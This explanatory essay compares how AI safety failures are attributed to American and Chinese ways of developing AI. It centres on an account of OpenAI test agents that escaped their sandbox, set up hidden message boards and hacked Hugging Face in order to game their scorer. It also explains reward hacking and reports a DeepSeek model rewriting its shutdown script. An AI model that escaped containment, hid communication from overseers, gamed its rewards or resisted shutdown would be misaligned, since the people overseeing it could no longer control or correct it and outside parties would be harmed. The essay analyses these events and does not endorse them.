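# Whether AI safety failures reflect a national model of development, and how China and the West are compared

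## What is being compared: failures, practices and national models

An AI safety failure is an event or test result in which an AI system causes harm, breaks set limits or helps someone do harm, contrary to what its developer intended. Commentators often attribute such failures to the developer's country, blaming commercial haste if the developer is American and secrecy if it is Chinese. Some also blame national culture. These explanations assume a national model of development, which is the typical way a country funds, builds, releases and regulates technology, including its institutions and the habits of its firms. Other researchers doubt that the country matters much and point to training methods that developers use everywhere, the growing capability of the systems, and the management of individual companies.

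In July 2026, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was testing AI agents, systems that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out of their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Does the incident reflect the technology, OpenAI, American institutions or American culture?

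### Four levels of explanation

Most of these readings appeared soon after the break-in. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, blamed the technology. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes her on "faulty reward functions" (badly chosen measures of success in training) and on the limits of closed test environments. A forum post, *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, counted the break-in as the third incident in a pattern at one company. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, pointed to institutions, complaining of "no real regulations" in a statement that appeared in Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). According to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, some Chinese media presented the affair as another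 case of dangerous American AI losing control, while others were more cautious. That framing, like much of the wider debate, names a country but leaves open whether its laws, markets or people are at fault.

The best-known precedent for explaining safety failures by national culture comes from nuclear power. Many people remember the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 as a product of Soviet communism, and the Fukushima disaster of 2011 as a product of Japanese "groupism", a tendency to act as members of a group. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *From “Soviet” to “Japanese” nuclear disasters* (2026) accepts that culture played an important part at Fukushima, but calls the framing highly misleading because blaming one country's poor managers hides a danger that exists worldwide.

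Each level of explanation leads to different expectations about firms other than the one that failed. Applied to the OpenAI case, they look like this:

| Where the cause lies | Other American firms | Similar firms abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Technology: training methods and capability | The same kind of failure once their agents are as capable | The same kind of failure, in China as much as in Europe |
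| Company: one developer's management and priorities | Fewer such failures, unless they are run the same way | No pattern by country |
| Institutions: law, regulators, investors, competition | Similar failures, because they face the same law and market | Fewer failures where law and incentives are better |
| Culture: values and habits across a population | Similar failures, and in other industries besides AI | A different record even with the same rules and methods |

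"Culture" in the last row means national culture. A company's safety culture, its shared attitudes and habits towards risk, belongs in the company row.

The break-in resulted from agents leaving their test environment to look for answers. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviewed the technical papers that Chinese developers published in 2026 and found that Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek had all reported agents using whatever network access they had to seek answers outside the test. This would be expected if the technology were the cause, and it counts against the view that the behaviour is peculiar to OpenAI or to America. But none of the papers disclosed an agent breaking through a properly secured environment or causing a security incident at an outside company. Causes at different levels could each explain that difference: weaker agents, more careful developers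 or less candid ones.

More than one level can contribute to the same failure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes analysing a single incident as a search for technical, organisational and contextual factors. A training method can produce a bad tendency, a company can overlook it, and the law can leave the company free to take that risk. Explanations at all four levels can be made to fit one break-in, so only comparison across firms and countries can show how much each level contributes.

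### Agents, sandboxes and reward hacking

How much the technology accounts for these failures depends on how they happen. Developers test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that restricts what an agent can run and whether its actions reach the outside world. Few sandboxes are completely sealed, because an agent may need to install software to do its work. OpenAI's sandbox had a service for that purpose.

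A safeguard is a measure, built into a model or the service around it, that stops the model from helping with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses the word more broadly, for any protective measure against harm from AI. Developers sometimes lower the safeguards during a test to see the full extent of what a model can do, as OpenAI did in July. The result of such a test is evidence about capability and containment, but much weaker evidence about the product that customers use.

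An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so it can monitor how people use the model and tighten the safeguards later. Once weights are public, users can remove the safeguards with fairly little effort. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones, depending on the capability. This kind of delay between groups of models is called a capability lag. Several leading Chinese models are open-weight, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private. A test that compares a Chinese model with an American one therefore often also compares an open-weight model with a closed and slightly more advanced one.

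Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by a route its designers did not intend. It arises in reinforcement learning, a method of training in which a system tries many courses of action and receives a numerical reward for the results. It comes about as follows:

1. The developer wants something that is hard to measure, such as a well-driven race or a properly repaired program.
2. The developer picks a measurable stand-in, such as points in a game or a set of automated tests.
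3. Training adjusts the system so that actions with high rewards become more likely.
4. Some actions earn the reward without achieving what the developer wanted. Training strengthens these too, because only the reward enters the calculation.
5. A more capable system tries more routes, and so comes upon gaps that a weaker one would have missed.

The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players understand the goal as finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but none directly for progress around it. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and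 knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

Google DeepMind (2020) explained the result as a problem of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it learns faster. These extra rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based scheme gives every position *s* on the course a number Φ(*s*) that rises towards the finish, and rewards the boat by Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) for moving from *s* to *s′*. If later rewards are not discounted, a boat that circles back to where it started gets a total of zero, because the gains and losses cancel. The targets in CoastRunners were not potential-based, since every lap of the lagoon brought the boat back to the same place with more points.

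Agents that write software meet the same problem with higher stakes. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba studied it in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Their agents had to repair faults in real programs, and the reward depended on whether the repaired program passed a set of tests. About 60 per cent of all attempts passed. The agent fetched a copy of the solution in 4 per cent of attempts, and 72 per cent of those passed. Attempts in which the agent tampered with the testing software passed less often, about 41 per cent of the time. Looking up the answer therefore tended to bring higher rewards, and training on those rewards would have encouraged more of it.

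The Qwen team call reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective", but their own results show that developers can do a good deal to reduce it. After they filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored how the agents worked, the share of problems that agents solved by cheating fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent across three sets of test problems, and the share they solved honestly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. OpenAI likewise says, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, though some slip through. The tendency seems to come from the training method, in China as in the United States. How much of it remains in a finished model depends on how much work the developer puts into finding and removing it, which differs between companies and might turn out to differ between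 countries.

### Rules, practices and outcomes

When people compare countries, "safer" can refer to rules, safety practices or outcomes. Rules are the laws, regulations and standards that bind developers. Safety practices are what developers do to prevent failures, such as testing, publishing risk policies and reporting incidents. Outcomes are the failures that occur and the harm they cause. A country can lead on one of these and trail on another, so arguments go wrong when they treat evidence about one as evidence about the others.

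Strong regulation in a region does not guarantee that its companies have strong safety practices, as the European case illustrates. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies from A to F on evidence up to early June 2026. The Index describes the European Union as a leader in AI safety regulation, yet it ranks Mistral, the top European developer, last of the nine. One likely reason is that some European compliance deadlines had not yet passed when the evidence closed. Another is that the panel graded more than legal compliance. It marked Mistral down partly because its leaders play down the most extreme risks, which a company can do without breaking the law. The low grade does not show that Mistral's models have hurt more people than other companies' models have.

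The contrast is reversed for incident reporting, where China has the firmer rule but American companies are more open in practice. The United States has no comprehensive federal law that guarantees public disclosure, as Colville points out, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several security incidents involving their agents. (In the July case Hugging Face, the victim, went public first.) Since 2025, China's national rules have required organisations to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, though not to the public. Counts of published incidents will therefore be higher for the United States, whichever country has more incidents.

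Ratings can also make government rules look like company practices. The Future of Life Institute notes that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no published safety framework, and that their grades in its Index largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment.

Outcomes depend on rules and practices, but also on how capable the models are and how much people use them. A careful company with the strongest model and hundreds of millions of users may well record more failures than a careless one with few users. Good monitoring also raises the count by finding failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. The public cares most about outcomes, but there is less evidence about them than about rules or practices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that systematic data on how common and severe AI harms are remains limited for most risks.

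### Developers and their countries

The main American developers in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The main Chinese developers are Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI, maker of the GLM models), Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi), MiniMax and Xiaomi. Europe has one comparable developer, Mistral of France, so statements about how European developers behave are largely about Mistral.

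"Western" is a poor unit of comparison. It groups the European Union, which has an extensive AI law, with the United States, which has no comprehensive federal equivalent. It also groups very different companies. Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's ranking and Mistral came last, so an average for "the West" would describe neither company. The three failing grades went to one American, one Chinese and one European company. Most of the evidence behind claims about Western AI concerns a handful of American companies, and "American" describes that evidence more accurately.

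Some companies are hard to assign to one country. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's most advanced models, has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet, an American company. It should count as American if investors and competition drive safety failures, but as at least partly British if the surrounding culture does, because many of its researchers live and work in Britain.

Open-weight models further weaken the link between a failure and a single country, because the company that trains a model and the company that runs it may be in different countries. Hugging Face, which Geo News places in New York, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack after leading American models had refused to process the data. If GLM-5.2 had caused damage during that work, an incident database could have listed the case under China, where Z.ai trained the model, or under the United States,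 where Hugging Face chose to run it.

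## The view that AI failures come from the American way of developing technology

The argument that American institutions produce AI failures relies heavily on the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research, two American groups that study AI risk, published an independent one. Together, the reports give enough detail to check most steps of the argument.

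### The break-in and the August reports

The trouble began in May, when OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. In many of the training exercises, agents were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with one another. OpenAI found that on 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in the service that supplied software to the sandboxes. Agents came to use this service as a message board, and two weeks later one of them reached the internet through it.

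One OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call traced it to the message board but decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it failed. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and testing resumed. The leaders of that response did not know the board existed.

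The test that led to the break-in was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. Of these tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have no solution. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. On 8 July, one of them set up a new message board and asked for help.

About 1,200 agents used the new board over the following days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR and Redwood. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including login credentials for its security monitoring tool.

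Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Three days later OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

METR and Redwood found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Early accounts had described the attack as a search for the answers to the test. But within four hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce an answer to any task without solving it. They then worried that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

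OpenAI blames reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Its training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software broke into the original, copied it and received a high reward. The test setup also mattered. In a passage that CyberScoop quotes, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's public instructions and software.

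METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to study only the agents' behaviour, not the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. Their investigation therefore cannot show whether commercial pressure played a part. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI.

### The case against the American model

Chinese commentators wrote about the incident within days. An opinion writer in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, attacked what the writer described as Silicon Valley's belief that "closed AI systems equal security". The writer argued that closed models compromise safety when defenders cannot get the tools they need to investigate a threat. The writer saw a larger danger in "digital feudalism", in which AI looks widely accessible but control over its future "remains firmly in private hands", and said that China, by contrast, was providing open-source AI as a public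 good.

The same newspaper's news pages carried a similar charge. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) reported the view of Chen Jing, vice president of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, that the incident had exposed "structural flaws in the US' closed approach to AI development". Xinhua, the state news agency, published an analysis titled *新闻分析丨美AI测试失控 中国模型如何“救场”* (2026) [News analysis: US AI test runs out of control, how a Chinese model "saved the day"]. It credited Chinese models with "unique advantages" that gave them an important role in global AI development.

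Wei Wei, a former correspondent for China Central Television, made the case more mildly in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. In *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, Wei (2026) wrote, "An American company found itself under attack by American artificial intelligence systems." Wei left open whether this was a turning point, but suggested that the main contest in AI may now be over who builds "the most effective system to govern" it.

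American critics reached some of the same conclusions without the comparison with China. David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, refused to praise OpenAI for its candour. "I will celebrate when they stop putting my life at risk," he said in remarks collected by Common Dreams. His group wants to end what it calls "the race to replace humanity". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute said that the government could not depend on companies to volunteer safety information. Common Dreams blamed President Trump, Congress and the industry's lobbyists for opposing regulation, and noted that officials defend fast development by pointing to competition with China.

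No single writer makes the whole argument, but it can be put together from these pieces:

1. American AI is in the hands of private firms that race one another, which leads them to take risks.
2. These firms largely regulate themselves, because federal law asks little of them.
3. They keep their strongest models closed, so outsiders can use them only on the companies' terms.
4. Dangerous failures therefore follow from the first two conditions, and the third leaves defenders without the tools to deal with them.

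The American critics supply the first two premises, and Global Times supplies the third. Global Times objects to a few companies having too much control, whereas Krueger objects to companies racing. Both objections can hold, since a few dominant firms can race one another, but the remedies conflict. Giving powerful models to many more developers would weaken the dominant firms but add competitors to the race.

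### Competition and self-regulation

OpenAI's conduct before the break-in is consistent with haste. Its staff let a test continue after an alert, and the company restarted testing days after agents had overwhelmed a shared service. But poor communication would explain much of this too, since the people who had seen the message board and the people who handled the July outage did not have the same information. Competition did not stop OpenAI from delaying several large training runs and the release of its next model, Astra, though it did so only after the damage was public.

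Axios reports that in the weeks after the break-in, two other American companies, Anthropic and Meta, said their models had hacked real systems during tests. This makes it harder to blame OpenAI's management alone. One would expect such failures if the first premise were true, but also if the cause were a shared training method applied to very capable models.

Chinese AI companies also compete for investors and users. Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, raised about $4 billion in a Hong Kong share sale in July, and its share price had risen almost ninefold since January, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA. Cheng (2026) reports in *Open-source AI fuels global tech ecosystem* that Moonshot released Kimi K3 the same month, while Alibaba and DeepSeek were preparing their own large models. A critic who blames the American model in particular would have to show that competition is fiercer or less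 restrained in the United States.

GLM-5.2 also showed a tendency to cheat. Goniomma's *Open weights close in on the frontier* (2026), a daily news digest, reports Z.ai's disclosure that the model learned during training to download solutions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Z.ai responded with a two-stage filter.

The US government does not leave the AI industry entirely to regulate itself. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block the distribution of two Anthropic models, after reports that users could get around one model's safeguards on hacking tasks. It also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its safeguards. Forlini (2026) describes both steps in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*.

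But both interventions concerned the release of models, and the break-in happened during an internal test. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents' activity, and an unreleased research model accounted for most of the rest. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a former adviser on AI regulation in the British government, therefore asked for rules that cover models used inside companies. On this reading, the second premise is fairly strong, because the American government paid attention to products and OpenAI decided for itself how to contain its experiments.

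It is less clear that a better law would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitoring it now runs on its agents' written reasoning could have revealed the unusual activity a day before they got into Hugging Face. *AI智能体入侵“抱抱脸”事件调查报告提示* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, takes this admission from Wired. A law could have required such monitoring, but OpenAI could also have installed it without one. American authorities did act afterwards. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and Alabama's issued a subpoena.

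### Closed models and the help from GLM-5.2

According to this argument, closed models both helped cause the failure and hindered the people who had to respond to it. There is little evidence that they helped cause it. The agents escaped because of flaws in OpenAI's infrastructure and monitoring, and a company that planned to publish its model's weights could have made the same mistakes while testing the model. Publishing the weights would also let users remove the safeguards, a risk that a University of Oxford researcher raises in Xinhua's own analysis.

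The second claim is much better supported. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that its investigators turned to GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on leading commercial models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Running GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers also kept stolen credentials from leaving its systems. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models that refused as Claude Opus and Claude Fable. Both are made by Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the attack.

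These refusals are a real drawback of safeguards, but they came after the intrusion and so cannot have caused it. OpenAI's agents had been running with safeguards turned down, while the investigators ran into safeguards that were too blunt for their work. People who want more restrictions on AI and people who want fewer can therefore both cite the incident as support.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, drew the second lesson, seeing "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". Global Times, by contrast, used the same refusals to condemn the power of American companies. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, took neither position. It called the refusals "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an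 attack.

A developer can allow its closed model to help defenders. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted users greater access to its models for security work. In a Reuters report carried by CNA, Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, recommended a similar approach, in which access depends on who is asking. The weakness of this approach is that a company needs approval before an attack begins, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model during one.

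Some accounts also exaggerated what GLM-5.2 did. The headline of Wei's article says it stopped the attack, and Global Times says it helped "resolve the threat". According to Hugging Face, its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. GLM-5.2 then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events and helped the team do in hours what would usually take days. ChinaTalk reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read both August reports closely and wrote that he had not "seen evidence that open source models provided any significant real-time defense".

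Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, gave the model more credit, telling CNBC that the company had been "able to contain it very quickly using this model". Patel's finding is limited because the reports he read deal mainly with OpenAI's agents, not Hugging Face's defences. The two views may differ less than they seem to, since the analysis showed which credentials the agents had touched, and a security team needs to know that to shut an intruder out. On the available evidence, GLM-5.2 helped to investigate the attack and perhaps to clean up after it, but did not repel it.

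The model's usefulness depended more on its openness than on its nationality. An American open-weight model of similar ability could have done the same work. Global Times nearly concedes this when it denies that developers choose open models for their "origin of country". The United States is also less closed than the argument requires, because only a few leading American developers take the "closed approach". Hugging Face is an American company built on sharing open models, and Chen and colleagues report that almost 200 Silicon Valley companies urged Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

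### The limits of a single case

Even if all the premises were true, one break-in could not show that the American way of developing technology caused it, because OpenAI differs from most Chinese developers in several ways besides nationality. Its models were among the strongest in the world, and it was giving them an extremely difficult hacking test. It also let some of them reason at far greater length than its products allow, and those agents were responsible for most of the incident.

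American institutions might still have contributed indirectly. Investors' willingness to pay for enormous computing power is part of the American model, and that computing power helped make the agents so persistent. On this account, the national model matters because it produces powerful systems early, rather than because it produces careless companies. If so, Chinese developers will face the same danger once they can run agents on a similar scale.

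### Disagreement in the Chinese coverage

Many Chinese writers did not treat the break-in as an American problem. Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper of China's Ministry of Science and Technology, ran its first long piece under a headline about a Chinese model saving the day (Cui, 2026, *热点回应丨OpenAI模型失控，中国开源模型“救场”*), but the experts it quoted gave technical explanations. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at a government think tank, said the abilities of OpenAI's model had outgrown the limits people had set for it. He thought coarse safeguards could backfire in an emergency and proposed making them more precise. In the newspaper's August article, Zhang blamed no country and focused on how separate agents had managed to cooperate.

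Xinhua's tone changed as well. In the agency's report on the August investigations, *调查：OpenAI约700个智能体入侵“抱抱脸”*, Wu (2026) gives the number of agents, the dates and the damage, and does not mention GLM-5.2. A Chinese article published in translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, mixes the two approaches. It mentions the investigators' switch to a Chinese model, but it opens by warning that readers' own phones and computers could be the next target, then calls for serious thought about AI safety.

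ChinaTalk doubts that Beijing necessarily ordered the patriotic version, since Chinese media know that nationalism sells. Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, largely ignored the national comparison. He worried more that an agent never gets tired. A human hacker who has failed several hundred times may decide that the target is not worth the effort, but an agent can fail ten thousand times and still get in on the next attempt. Zhou advised setting firm limits in advance on an agent's running time, computing power, permissions and network access, and cutting it off as soon as it behaves abnormally.

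## The view that Chinese AI is less safe because of how China develops technology

Critics of Chinese AI mostly base their arguments on China's political system and the way its companies release models, rather than on a single incident. Remler (2026) makes the broadest version of this case in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He accepts that some dangers, such as AI acting outside human control, may not be unique to Chinese systems, but he holds that the most significant risks are "products of the political system" that builds the AI.

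Three arguments support this view. The first is that Chinese regulators use "safety" largely to mean control of political speech, so developers focus on controlling that speech. The second is that Chinese companies publish their models' weights and so lose control of the safeguards. The third is that China has few independent groups or journalists who could expose a company's faults.

### Safety as political control

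In Mandarin, "safety" and "security" are generally the same word, as Webster notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A Chinese official who promises AI safety may mean the safety of users, the security of computer networks or the security of Communist Party rule.

Alex Colville argued in July 2025 that the Chinese idea of AI safety puts Party rule first. Writing for the China Media Project, which researches Chinese media, he disputed a growing belief that Chinese and American ideas of AI safety were converging. Seventeen Chinese companies had signed an AI safety pledge in December 2024, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, saw in it "a surprising consensus" between developers in the two countries. Colville answered that ten of the 17 had also helped draft an official standard for chatbots, which he considered a better guide to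 what they meant by safety.

This standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect that November. A developer must write at least 2,000 test questions, update them at least monthly, and guard against 31 listed risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first on the list, which also includes risks that any country would list. Colville also found a set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard. They treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible terrorism.

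ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* points out that the standard is only "recommended" and has no legal force of its own. Colville would reply that a company must register its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before legally launching it, and that the regulator applies the standard during registration.

Colville then tried three Chinese models, asking each in English, "can you recommend any Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programs?" Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 named no programmes and praised the government's work to preserve ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some, along with government-sponsored ones. When asked about Taiwan's move to democracy, GLM-4.5 replied that "there is no such thing as a 'democratization process' in Taiwan". Colville reached the DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, an outside marketplace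 for AI models, which suggests that its answer came from training rather than from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

The test covered only three models and a few questions, but few people dispute that Chinese developers train their models to follow the Party line. The argument also depends on the claim that work on political content leaves less effort for other dangers. The best evidence for this is in a later China Media Project article, for which Colville easily got DeepSeek and Alibaba chatbots to explain how to make drugs, explosives and biological weapons. But he used a trick to get the weapons instructions and asked the political questions plainly, so the results don't show that these companies are stricter about Taiwan than about anthrax. A fair comparison would use the same trick on both. If it broke the political restrictions just as easily, the companies' safeguards would more likely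 be weak in general, perhaps for lack of money or experience.

Industry insiders said in February 2026 that Chinese companies were reducing AI risks in their own way and should not be judged through a Western lens, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*. This objection has some force where countries disagree about what a chatbot may say, but much less where they agree, as with help making biological weapons, which Chinese standards bodies also treat as a danger. The insiders also concede part of Colville's point, since he too thinks that Chinese developers mean something different by safety.

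Official documents provide a stronger reply. When China's main AI standards body, known as TC260, revised its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found an "unwavering focus" on information content, but also new attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. The documents of 2026 go further:

- In May, the internet regulator and two other government bodies listed "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, and required developers to get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* adds that a mandatory standard for agents is in preparation.
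- In July, President Xi Jinping called for better measures against loss of control in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.
- In September, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warned of models that deceive their testers, disable a shutdown script or break out of a test environment and into real systems outside.

Remler wrote in June that Chinese AI governance is "not about safety in the Western sense". That is hard to reconcile with the September framework, which gives warnings that an American safety group could have written. Xi's speech is more ambiguous. Webster cites Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at Carnegie, who thinks "control" in the speech means more than preventing AI from going rogue. In a Reuters report carried by The Standard, Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, said that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks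 but frame and rank them differently. A weaker version of Colville's claim still holds. Regulators now care about several kinds of danger, but political content was their first concern and still has the most developed rules.

Colville and Remler blame China's ruling party and its regulators, and neither claims that Chinese engineers or citizens value safety less. Their argument would be much weaker if Chinese safeguards against weapons and hacking caught up with the best American ones while the political rules stayed as strict, because that would show that developers can follow those rules and still build strong safeguards.

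### Open weights as a Chinese problem

In December 2025, Shakeel Hashim argued against DeepSeek's open releases in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, after the company published a model called V3.2 with no sign of safety testing. He thought V3.2 was probably too weak to be dangerous, but he worried that a later model would cross a dangerous threshold without anyone checking first, and that once a model is out, "it can't be taken back". He cited Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a precedent. This image generator turned out after its release to be able to produce sexual images of children, and copies still circulated widely after its withdrawal.

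Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the American security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. These attacks support the argument only if the hackers ran downloaded copies of the model, since DeepSeek can cut off people who use its own service.

Meta and Google in the United States and Mistral in Europe have also published model weights, and The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) shows that users can quickly remove the safeguards from American models too. The argument about China therefore has to be about degree. Webster observes that American companies keep even their trailing models closed, while China "apparently shares its best with everyone". Chinese open-weight models also made up seven of the ten most-used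 models on OpenRouter in August 2026, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would not stop bad actors elsewhere from getting comparable models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) also doubts that sanctions on Chinese companies would limit what models already in circulation can do. These objections are to the proposed remedies, and could be right even if open release makes Chinese models more dangerous.

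### Rules for services, not models

Chinese regulation has left developers fairly free to publish model weights because it mainly covers services offered to the public. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a 2024 document translated by CSET, preceded the chatbot standard. It applies to "service providers" and requires them to assess the safety of what they offer. A company needs approval to open a chatbot to the Chinese public, but until recently it could put the model's weights on a foreign website and treat them as a research tool.

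A Bulgarian news article, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* [China, too, has become worried about safety], describes the system this way. It also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety tests for only 3.6 per cent, or about 31, of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Nine companies can hardly have produced 857 flagship models, so the total probably includes many minor versions that few developers anywhere would test separately.

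The Chinese approach has a serious rationale. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, an American podcast sponsored by Anthropic, explained it in *Nathan Goes to China* after two weeks in the country. He said that American safety researchers consider the worst an open model could do in anyone's hands, while Chinese regulators assume that hardly anyone will run a trillion-parameter model at home, so they watch the businesses that offer such models to the public. That assumption is reasonable for a teenager or a person in a mental health crisis, but less so for a criminal group or a foreign government, which can pay for the hardware.

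Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, gives the service view some support. He told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do. But downloading the weights leaves out much of that system. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a Concordia AI test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12 per cent of the time with the provider's filters on, and 40 per cent without them.

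Regulating services also works better inside China than outside it. The podcast's host found that Chinese officials and researchers seem relaxed about open weights partly because they believe the state could recall a dangerous model. It could pressure cloud providers, remove the model from websites, and perhaps find unregistered operators from their electricity use. "The Chinese internet does forget," the host said. No other government has that power, so a model that Beijing could withdraw at home would stay available abroad. This is the most distinctively Chinese part of the open-weights argument, because the people who permit the release bear less of the risk.

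### Why Chinese companies publish weights

Chinese firms have commercial reasons to release their models openly. Webster explains that open release brings a young company attention, investors and staff. It also suits companies that are short of advanced chips, because they struggle to serve many users while training their next model. Beijing gains influence abroad and a cheap competitor to expensive American products. These are mostly a challenger's motives, so the argument is more about market position than culture. Institutions also matter, because the government could stop the releases and has chosen not to.

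If market position is the cause, companies should become more guarded as they catch up. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' ability to help with hacking. This partial turn came within about a year of Colville's claim, in late 2025, that Xi's promise to deepen open-source cooperation with the world made a U-turn "an impossibility". Colville also wrote that open source had been a key national strategy since 2021.

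DeepSeek followed on 3 December 2026 with a policy on when it will publish weights. As TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains, the company will judge its website and its downloadable models separately. It will compare each new model with existing ones on cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

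| The new model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Measures to reduce the risk, tests without the service's filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| At least equal to the leading closed models | A documented margin of safety below the company's "red lines", as well as committee approval |

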